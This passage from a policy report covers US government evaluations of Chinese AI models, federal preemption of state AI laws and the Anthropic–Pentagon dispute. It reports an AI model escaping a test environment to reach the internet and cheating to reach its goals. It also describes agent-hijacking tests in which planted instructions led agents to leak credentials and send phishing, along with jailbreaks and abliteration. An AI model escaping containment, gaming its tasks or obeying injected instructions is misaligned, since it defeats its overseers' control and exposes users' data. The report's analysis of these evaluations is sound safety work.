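The first evaluation, published on 30 September 2025, used all four kinds of test. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, including public ones and private ones it had built with universities and other federal agencies. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) called the evaluation the first comprehensive government assessment of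 DeepSeek against leading US models.

The best American model beat DeepSeek's best model, V3.1, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, GPT-5 scored about 74% and V3.1 scored 40%. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, their scores were less than one percentage point apart.

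CAISI tested security by planting malicious instructions in simulated tasks that the models carried out as agents. Agents based on R1-0528, the most secure DeepSeek model, were on average 12 times more likely than the American frontier models to obey those instructions. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that the older R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, against 4% for the American models.

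In the safeguard test, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when the testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading party narratives as the American ones, but the underlying rates were fairly low. In one dataset, Ticong reported, V3.1 agreed with misleading party claims in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models.

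CAISI also found that GPT-5-mini cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance across 13 benchmarks. DeepSeek's list prices were lower, but CAISI measured the total cost of finishing a task, including retries. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* noted that CAISI had chosen a smaller American model so that its performance would be similar to V3.1's, and that CAISI had acknowledged the limits of such a comparison.

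The finding on adoption is the least convincing. NIST's summary lists adoption among the areas where DeepSeek lagged, but it also reports that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January. In its first four weeks, DeepSeek's V3.1 received 97.5 million queries on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models. According to Ticong, that was about 25% more than the American open-weight model used for comparison received.

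### What the 94% and 8% figures show

In CAISI's tests, a common jailbreak defeated DeepSeek's refusals almost every time. The basic finding does not depend on those tests, because researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania had found the same weakness eight months earlier. Fortune (2025) reported that R1 blocked none of the 50 common jailbreak prompts they tried, whereas OpenAI's o1-preview gave harmful answers 26% of the time.

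The size of the gap is harder to interpret because models can have two layers of protection. Developers train a model to refuse some requests, and these model-level safeguards come with the weights. Companies that host a model can add system-level safeguards, which are filters that check the model's inputs and outputs. Someone who downloads a model gets only the model-level safeguards.

Ticong reported that CAISI tested the models on weights it ran locally. This can only be true of the DeepSeek models and gpt-oss, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not release the weights of GPT-5 or Opus 4. CAISI would have had to test those two through a hosted service, and NIST's summary does not state which filters were active there. If filters were on, the 8% for the US models includes results from models with extra protection, while the 94% for DeepSeek comes from a model alone.

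CAISI described its test set-up more explicitly in July 2026, when it tested a model from another Chinese company, Z.ai. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) says that in the security and safeguard tests, the American models had the same filters as their public versions, while the Chinese models had no added filters. CAISI ran the Chinese models on servers it rented and warned that the developers' hosted versions might give different results.

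That comparison is useful to a business choosing between renting GPT-5 and running DeepSeek itself, because the business would face roughly that difference in protection. It is a poor measure of how well each company trained its model to refuse. The fairest American model to compare for that purpose would be gpt-oss, which is also open-weight, but NIST's summary gives only a combined figure for the American models.

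The figures also do not measure how much harm a jailbroken model could do, since a model can comply with a request and still give useless instructions. Even perfect resistance to jailbreaking would not make an open-weight model such as gpt-oss or R1 safe, because a determined user can alter the weights to remove its refusals, a technique called abliteration. The 94% figure is best understood as a measure of how easy casual misuse is.

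Users can also add safeguards to open-weight models. Huawei and Zhejiang University, for example, produced DeepSeek-R1-Safe, which Huawei says blocks nearly all common threats.

### Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI's next two evaluations left out security and safeguards. In November 2025 it tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released that month. CAISI found it to be the most capable Chinese model at the time but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. Both models scored 40% on the cyber benchmark Cybench, but on another, CVE-Bench, Kimi scored 50.5% and V3.1 scored 36.7%. On SMT 2025, a set of mathematics problems, Kimi scored 93.1% and beat every American model in the comparison.

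CAISI also asked Kimi political questions in four languages. Kimi agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English, and showed little sign of censorship in Spanish or Arabic. These figures are not comparable with DeepSeek's from September, because CAISI had since expanded its set of questions. The difference between languages suggests that testing only in English could miss most of a model's political slant.

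In its first month, Kimi had only a tenth as many downloads on the model-sharing site Hugging Face as R1 had in its own first month.

In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine capability benchmarks covering cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. DeepSeek's own results suggested that V4 was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were roughly two months old. CAISI (2026) concluded that V4 was closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

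One reason for the disagreement is the choice of tests. CAISI included its own private benchmark, PortBench, in which a model must rewrite a program in a different programming language. The tasks were new to V4, which scored 44%, against 78% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. CAISI said it had committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results. It also reproduced DeepSeek's published score on a science benchmark, which makes it unlikely that a faulty setup caused V4's poor results.

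This time the Chinese model was cheaper on most benchmarks. V4 cost less than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven, with differences ranging from 53% less to 41% more. CAISI excluded American models that performed significantly worse than V4 or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini.

### How CAISI calculates the lag

The eight-month figure comes from a method developed for exams taken by people, called item response theory. CAISI treats each model as a student and each benchmark task as an exam question. It gives model *i* an ability, θᵢ, and task *j* a difficulty, δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is then:

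pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, weighting the five subject areas equally and the benchmarks within each area equally. It then converts each model's ability into a score like a chess Elo rating, on which a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving any given task.

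The last row of CAISI's results table gives these scores:

| | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated score | 1260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 800 ± 28 | 749 ± 46 |
| Lead over V4 | 460 | 199 | 0 | −51 |
| Odds relative to V4 | 14.1 | 3.1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Chance on a task that V4 solves half the time | 93% | 76% | 50% | 43% |

The lower three rows follow from the first. GPT-5.5 leads V4 by 460 points, so its odds of solving a task are about 14 times as high (10^(460/400)). GPT-5.5 therefore has a 93% chance of solving a task that V4 has an even chance of solving. The ranges for V4 and GPT-5.4 mini overlap, so the table does not show which is better.

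CAISI converts a score into a gap in months by finding the American model that performed about as well and comparing release dates. For V4, that model was GPT-5. CAISI also fitted trend lines to the best American and Chinese models over time, which likewise put the American lead at roughly eight months.

The lag in months depends heavily on the subjects tested. V4 matched GPT-5.5 on one mathematics benchmark, with 96% each, and came within six points on a difficult science test. It was far behind in hacking, software and abstract reasoning, which together make up three-fifths of the weighting. A suite with more mathematics and science would have produced a shorter lag. Release dates also reflect commercial decisions, so delaying a launch can make a company's rivals appear closer than they are.

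The Decoder read CAISI's chart as evidence that the gap was widening, but later results suggest it was narrowing. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as capable as GPT-5.2 from the previous December, a lag of six months. In cyber tasks it matched Opus 4.6, which was then four months old.

UK AISI tested V4 and GLM-5.2 on its own cyber tasks. It estimated that open models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The eight-month figure is therefore a reasonable estimate for one model in April 2026, but not a fixed measure of the gap between the two countries.

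### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

CAISI (2026) again assessed safeguards and security in its evaluation of GLM-5.2. It published the evaluation on 17 July 2026, about five weeks after press reports that the White House had stopped it from publishing assessments. CAISI thought the model was probably the most capable open-weight system at the time of its release, and called its performance on safeguards and security "mixed".

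The safeguard results depended on how the testers framed the request. CAISI wrote 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose, and GLM-5.2 refused most of them. Even when a public jailbreak got past its refusals, the answers often contained less useful detail than before. But when the testers asked GLM-5.2 to work as an agent and develop exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws), it refused none of the ten tasks. An attacker could therefore avoid most refusals by leaving out the malicious purpose.

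GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than the American ones. CAISI graded the answers for compliance and detail but did not check whether they were correct.

The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a worse result from SaferAI, a non-profit. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks, whereas Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it. The two sets of results are compatible if SaferAI's tasks, like CAISI's exploit tasks, had no stated malicious purpose.

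GLM-5.2 did better on agent hijacking. None of 31 publicly available attacks succeeded against it in CAISI's simulated office. GLM-5.2 withstood tailored attacks from CAISI's automated system for longer than the other open-weight models, but not for as long as the American closed ones. The second test covered only one malicious task and one way of delivering it, so it is weaker evidence.

A week after Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July, CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, published a joint evaluation of the model's cyber abilities, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One of its two main tests, ExploitBench, uses 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, to measure how far a model gets towards a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against about 76% for the leading American models. It never achieved the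 most serious outcome, running its own code on the target, which the American models did on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

The other test was The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5. Kimi completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The testers concluded that Kimi could attack small, poorly defended networks on its own if someone gave it initial access, but noted that the simulation had no active defenders.

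Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The American models had their system-level filters switched off, as they had in CAISI's capability tests of GLM-5.2. The capability gap therefore understates the practical danger from Chinese models, because a criminal may get more help from a weaker model that complies than from a stronger one whose filters block the request.

The institutes called their results preliminary, and small differences in scores deserve caution. GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench in the joint assessment but 21% in CAISI's own report a few days earlier. The joint assessment does not explain the difference.

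### How the mix of tests changed

| Evaluation | Capability | Security | Safeguards | Political content | Cost or adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, September 2025 | Yes | Agent hijacking | Jailbreaking | Yes | Both |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | Yes | No | No | Yes | Adoption |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | Yes | No | No | No | Cost |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Yes | Agent hijacking | Cyber and biology | No | No |
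| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Cyber only | No | Observed during cyber tests | No | No |

Cyber capability is the only subject that all five evaluations cover. CAISI left safeguards out of two reports and covered them again in July 2026, by which time Chinese models had become considerably better at hacking. It has published nothing on political content since its report on Kimi K2 Thinking.

Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with the Chinese Communist Party, objected to this omission in a letter to Lutnick. Khanna (2026) quoted the action plan's instruction that CAISI publish evaluations of Chinese models "for alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship". CAISI had stopped publishing this type of result. Khanna called this a refusal to publish and asked whether CAISI would test future models for propaganda.

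CAISI left political content out of its V4 report on 1 May, a month before the White House reportedly halted publication, so the reason for the omission is uncertain. CAISI may have run the tests and withheld the results, or it may have spent its small budget on cyber risks. The omission is a loss under the plan's terms, but only a small one for safety. A model that repeats propaganda can mislead its users, which is much less dangerous than helping someone attack a hospital's computers.

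### Lutnick's claims and CAISI's caveats

Lutnick introduced the September 2025 evaluation by saying it was "clear that American AI dominates", with DeepSeek "trailing far behind". He added that DeepSeek's weakness showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

CAISI's own text was much more cautious. MeriTalk quoted its statement that including models did not "assert their superiority over any other model on any specific task or in general". CAISI also called the results preliminary and said its measurements had known methodological limitations.

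The evidence supports part of Lutnick's claim. American models were clearly ahead in hacking and software, and were much harder to hijack or jailbreak. But they were barely ahead in general knowledge, and seven models from three companies are too few to rank two national industries. His conclusion about foreign AI has even less support. CAISI found faults in particular Chinese models, and a French or Canadian model might have none of them. GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking has since shown that not all Chinese models share these faults.

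### Hartford's criticism

Eric Hartford, who makes AI models without built-in refusals, published the most detailed attack on the DeepSeek evaluation, *The Demonization of DeepSeek*. He calls the evaluation a "political hit piece" and an act of industrial policy. He mainly argues that it blurs the difference between using DeepSeek's own service, which sends data to China, and running the weights on a private computer, which does not. He adds that CAISI found no backdoors, spyware or data theft.

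Hartford is right that downloading a model does not by itself expose data to its developer. None of the main findings NIST listed concern backdoors, although Lutnick had told CAISI to look for them. But the hijacking result does not depend on where the model runs. An agent on a private computer can read a malicious email and send the user's passwords to whoever wrote it, and Hartford says almost nothing about this risk.

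Hartford also objects that CAISI used private benchmarks, which outsiders cannot reproduce. This is a drawback, especially when the tester's parent department promotes American AI. But private tests keep developers from training their models on the answers. The V4 evaluation gives some reason to want them, since DeepSeek's model looked much better on the tests that DeepSeek selected. CAISI could address both concerns by letting an independent body rerun the private tests.

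Hartford is wrong that CAISI made no comparison with other open models, because gpt-oss was one of the four American models. He could fairly say that one was too few, and he names Llama and Mistral among those missing. By July 2026, CAISI was comparing GLM-5.2's safeguards with those of other open-weight models. His claim that gpt-oss is very easy to jailbreak would, if true, matter a great deal to the 94% and 8% comparison, but he offers no measurements.

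A stronger objection is that CAISI tested whether models repeated the Chinese government's claims but not whether American models repeated the American government's. It used the American models as a baseline for measuring Chinese propaganda, so the test could detect bias toward only one government. This fits CAISI's mission, which mentions foreign influence but not domestic influence.

The charge that CAISI designed its other tests to embarrass Chinese companies is less plausible. CAISI had developed its hijacking tests on an American model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It also published results that did not suit Lutnick's message, such as V4's lower costs and Kimi K2 Thinking's top score on SMT 2025.

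### Safety work and industrial competition

The series combines safety work with competitive intelligence, and the balance varies by report. The evaluations of Kimi K2 Thinking and V4 mostly show officials how close Chinese companies are to American ones. The GLM-5.2 report includes some competitive intelligence, such as Z.ai's 2025 revenue of $105 million and its value on the Hong Kong stock market. But most of that report, and almost all of the Kimi K3 assessment, covers what an attacker could do with a model that nobody can recall once its weights are public. UK AISI has described the cyber abilities of open models as a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

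Politicians have used the results for both purposes. Representative Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, told Axios that he hoped the DeepSeek evaluation would win support for a bill to ban the company's products from government devices. A ban on insecure software protects government data and also takes customers away from a foreign competitor. In a letter published by his office, Senator Ted Budd praised CAISI's public comparisons for helping American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese platforms, and asked the White House to let CAISI's research be published "to the extent possible".

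Kratsios accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 by distillation, meaning that it trained the model on answers from another model, Anthropic's Fable. The Decoder suggested that Kimi's weak cyber results fit the accusation, because Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests and would have kept such answers out of the training data. This is suggestive at most, since a company that had done little training on hacking would get similar results.

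The evaluations of Chinese models have a safety benefit because they have become one of the few ways for the public to see federal measurements of what American models can do. CAISI has to publish scores for American models to show how far behind a Chinese one is. Its GLM-5.2 report gives results for Anthropic's Mythos Preview with the system-level filters off, including 57% on ExploitBench, compared with 41% for GPT-5.5 and 21% for GLM-5.2.

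These evaluations are less useful for getting faults fixed. CAISI has not described doing the kind of work with DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai that it did with OpenAI on ChatGPT Agent, so its findings mainly help people decide which model to use and what protections to add.

The most important gap in the five evaluations is loss of control. Their main findings include no test of whether a model would act on its own initiative against its operator's wishes, although Lutnick's 2025 mission mentioned covert, malicious behaviour in adversaries' systems. According to Khanna, Kimi K3 escaped from a third party's testing environment in August 2026 and reached the open internet. A researcher who reported the escape said the model was very good at pursuing a goal "by any means necessary" and lacked the guardrails to stop it from cheating.

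## Federal action against limits set by the states and by Anthropic

CAISI's evaluations place no duties on developers, but some state laws do. Anthropic also wrote two limits into its terms for the Pentagon's use of its model, Claude. The Trump administration fought both the state laws and Anthropic's limits. Active opposition would be stronger evidence of retreat than a dropped mission or a small budget, because a government that only stops acting leaves others free to guard against the same harms.

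### From the moratorium to the executive order

Preemption is federal action that overrides or blocks state law on the same matter. Trump's allies first tried it in mid-2025, with a provision in the budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove this moratorium, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026) reported that Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, was instrumental in defeating it. A second attempt, in the annual defence bill, also failed.

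The AI Action Plan's funding condition for states followed three weeks later, and Trump went further on 11 December 2025 with Executive Order 14365. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes the order's two main measures. It required the attorney general to form an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws. States with "onerous" AI laws would also lose the federal broadband money not meant for building networks.

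The Commerce Department had to decide which state AI laws were onerous. California was especially exposed because it had enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025). *Trump afirma que EU se opone a "cualquier forma de regulación estricta"*, in the Mexican newspaper Excélsior, reported that the executive order exempts rules that protect children. The article mentions no exemption for laws on catastrophic risk.

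An executive order cannot repeal a state law, though it can direct federal lawyers to challenge one in court. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, made this point four days after Trump signed his order. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who welcomed the White House's later preemption proposal, agreed that the authority "ultimately lies" with Congress, as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026).

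### What happened to state laws in 2026

The Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI both sued over Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which mainly addressed discrimination by automated systems in decisions such as hiring. On 14 May 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies on notices. EPIC said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits may have hastened the rewrite, but no court had ruled by then, so they produced no judgment that could be used against other states.

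In July the Federal Trade Commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a policy statement that would treat state laws like Colorado's as preempted wherever they conflicted with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law.

The effect of the funding threat is harder to establish. Broadband Breakfast names no state that lost broadband money, but its account is a short chronology and could have left one out.

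California, New York and Illinois have passed laws specifically on frontier model safety. California's law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. On 29 November 2026, Broadband Breakfast was still asking whether the task force would produce a court ruling before Congress legislated, so the task force had probably not blocked any of the three laws by then. This does not rule out a pending suit or a challenge by a private company.

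The order also did not stop states from passing new laws. Six months after Trump signed it, states were "increasingly" regulating AI, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law even though the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, had asked him to veto it.

### Removing state duties or replacing them

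The measures Trump backed would have removed state frontier-safety duties without adding federal ones. Two House bills would have replaced the state duties with federal ones.

| Proposal | Effect on state laws | Federal safety duties in their place | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Ten-year freeze | None | Removed by the Senate |
| Task force and funding condition, December 2025 | Lawsuits; loss of broadband money | None | In force; no known court victory |
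| White House framework, March 2026 | Preemption of laws it considers too burdensome | None among the principles AP listed | A request to Congress |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Three-year bar on state laws about how developers build models | Safety plans, audits, incident reports and fines | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Bar on new state duties in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting | Duties on developers of the largest models | Introduced; under revision |
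| Revised FRONTIER Act, November 2026 | Stronger state laws survive | More incident reporting, disclosure and audits | Outline only |

The White House framework asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". AP listed the framework's principles as protecting children, containing electricity costs, respecting intellectual property, preventing censorship and educating Americans about AI. A federal law limited to those subjects could override the safety duties California places on developers without creating equivalent federal ones.

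Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who wants to make CAISI permanent, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote the Great American AI Act. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the bill would have required frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety plan, disclose their risk assessments before releasing a new model, and hire licensed auditors every six months. Each violation could have cost up to $1 million a day.

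The draft defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm had to come from a model that helped develop a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack, or took harmful action without meaningful human oversight. The draft would therefore have legally required developers to plan for loss of control, which Biden's order did not do. It would also have given CAISI $300 million over three years, about ten times its current budget.

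Critics quoted in Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) doubted that "federalizing" the three states' frontier laws differed much from eliminating them. The bill's audits and fines suggest that there was a difference, at least at first. But the transparency and audit duties would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them. States would have regained their powers at the same time and had to rebuild their protections.

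Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as Biden's reporting requirement. On 19 November, two weeks after Democrats won both houses of Congress, Trahan published an outline of a new version in which federal law would set a minimum and states could keep stricter rules. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that she may proceed without Obernolte, who had not yet agreed to the changes.

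Her version would probably need Trump's signature, because the Democrats' majorities are too small to override a veto on their own. On 19 November, Trump told a summit in Shenzhen that AI needs watching but that the United States opposes any strict regulation.

### One national rule or fifty

The administration's best argument is that AI models are sold nationwide, so a company should not have to satisfy fifty legislatures. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said the growing "patchwork" threatened innovation and America's lead over its competitors. State lawmakers introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, by CCIA's count. As an example of conflicting requirements, CCIA's head, Matt Schruers, cited laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they could use to do it. He added that the cost falls hardest on small businesses (Keith, 2026,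 *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

This is a good argument for one federal rule, but it does not justify removing state rules before a federal one exists. It is also weaker for frontier safety than for AI law in general, because only three states have frontier laws, and these apply to a handful of very large companies that can afford to comply. CCIA's estimate that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035 adds little support for preempting frontier laws, since it covers all state AI laws and rests on the group's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

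Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, replied to Schruers that states had acted because Congress had not. He called three years without state action "a lifetime in AI". But he thought the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, so he accepted much of the case for a national rule on frontier models. Butler wanted Congress to adopt the strongest state protections as the national standard. Fiefia and Butler disagree with the industry mostly about how strict a national rule should be.

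### Anthropic's two limits

The second dispute concerned a limit set by Anthropic. American intelligence and defence agencies had used its model, Claude, since 2024. The facts below come mainly from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which treats most of them as undisputed.

Anthropic's terms for military use were looser than its commercial ones. They allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not enforce these prohibitions by technical means, because it could not see how the Pentagon used the model. Under these terms, the Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

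That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

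Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that no supplier would have a veto over his department. He gave the company three days to agree to provide Claude without the limits. He said that if it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk or compel it to comply under the Defense Production Act, which Biden had used to make developers report on safety.

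Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. The Treasury, the State Department and several other agencies began removing Claude.

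The ban also reached safety work. The National Nuclear Security Administration, Anthropic's partner on nuclear safeguards, issued stop-work orders to the company. The court does not say whether the orders affected the safeguards. CAISI kept its testing agreement with Anthropic, although the quarrel may be why Collin Burns lost the directorship in April.

### Two courts, two results

Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March under two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. Judge Rita Lin in California suspended the ban and one of the two designations on 26 March. Lin (2026) said that her order neither required the Pentagon to use Claude nor prevented it from lawfully changing suppliers. In April, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation during what it called an active military conflict.

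On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost all its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair hearing. The government's entire rationale was set out in a four-page memo written after Trump and Hegseth had announced the ban. Its author, Under Secretary Emil Michael, called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat", but two days later he emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on a new contract.

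The memo had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. By the time of the ruling, the government had backed away from the claim that Anthropic had backdoor access. It also conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than other AI models whose workings are opaque. Anthropic showed that it cannot change a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the Pentagon tests each new model before use.

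The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one. Much of the difference comes from the wording of the two laws, which Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* compares. The law in Lin's case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the one the D.C. Circuit applied, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), covers manipulation by "any person". The majority held that FASCSA requires no hostile intent, but the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, disagreed.

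The majority also weighed the evidence differently from Lin. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the majority relied on a case in which Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at a federal agency, and on the government's claim that Anthropic had objected to a possible military operation. The judges found it reasonable to fear that people could die if a model stopped cooperating during an operation. Lin had given both incidents little weight. The agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic fixed the problem. Amodei had also told the Pentagon before the ban that he did not object to the operation.

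On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

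For now, Lin's permanent injunction stops the government from enforcing the broader designation and the agency actions that followed from it. The FASCSA designation remains in force, so the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its contracts and tell its contractors to remove it. Other agencies may use Anthropic's models, and the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying its Mythos model by around April, according to news reports that Lin cites.

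### A dispute about safety or about procurement

The Pentagon's best argument is that an elected government, bound by law, should decide how to use its weapons, because voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. If that is accurate, the arrangement could have been unworkable in combat. On this view, the dispute is about procurement, because the Pentagon wanted a product without conditions and Anthropic would not sell one. The D.C. Circuit majority largely agreed, finding that Hegseth acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its advocacy on AI safety.

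Anthropic did not dispute that the Pentagon makes military decisions. It repeatedly offered to help move the work to another supplier, which would have left the government in full control of its weapons. Notice & Comment, a law blog, pointed out that the Pentagon had chosen a rarely used security law over ordinary procurement channels. Unlike a procurement decision to change suppliers, barring military contractors from unrelated business with Anthropic would have punished the company far beyond the contract.

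The limit on autonomous weapons is also more closely related to safety than the limit on surveillance. Keeping an unreliable model out of weapons is a precaution against malfunction, which is AI safety in the ordinary sense. The surveillance limit concerns misuse by the government, which many people would call a civil liberties issue. Saying that a use is lawful is a weak answer to Amodei's objections in both cases, since a lawful use can still be unreliable, and his point about surveillance was that the law had not caught up.

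Even by the D.C. Circuit's account, Hegseth acted because Anthropic would not give up these limits. The administration therefore opposed a safety measure, whether or not it also had a legitimate interest in controlling its own purchases. But the measure restricted only the government's use of Claude. The administration did not ask Anthropic to weaken the safeguards that stop the public from using Claude to make weapons.

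Other developers may become less willing to set such limits. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* notes that the ruling could let the government use a law associated with hostile or compromised suppliers against any American company whose restrictions conflict with the government's operational needs. In January, Hegseth had already ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services permit "any lawful use".

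## The June 2026 executive order and the move to classified testing

While Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon over the use of Claude, the hacking abilities of another Anthropic model led the White House to change its testing policy. In 2025 the administration had left pre-deployment evaluation to CAISI and to companies that chose to cooperate. In June 2026 Trump ordered a classified benchmark for cyber capabilities, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, and White House officials asked OpenAI to limit the release of one of its models.

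### Mythos and the change of policy

Mythos Preview was the model that alarmed officials. Its ability to find software flaws helps both the people who maintain software and anyone who wants to break into it. If banks and hospitals can use such a model a few weeks before criminals can, they have time to repair the flaws it finds. This gave the government a reason to want early access and a say in who else got it.

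Trump's order does not name Mythos, and the White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, refers only to "new cyber and national security considerations". The connection comes from other accounts. The Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan Times reported that models such as Mythos had thrown the administration's hands-off strategy "into disarray". Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) also describes the order as an apparent reaction to the cybersecurity risks of frontier models.

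Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, says the company had spent the previous ten weeks working with officials as they developed the approach in the order. It lists the national cyber director's office, Kratsios's science office, the Treasury, the Commerce Department and national security agencies. These talks therefore began around late April, a month after a judge suspended Trump's ban on federal use of Anthropic's products.

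### What Trump ordered

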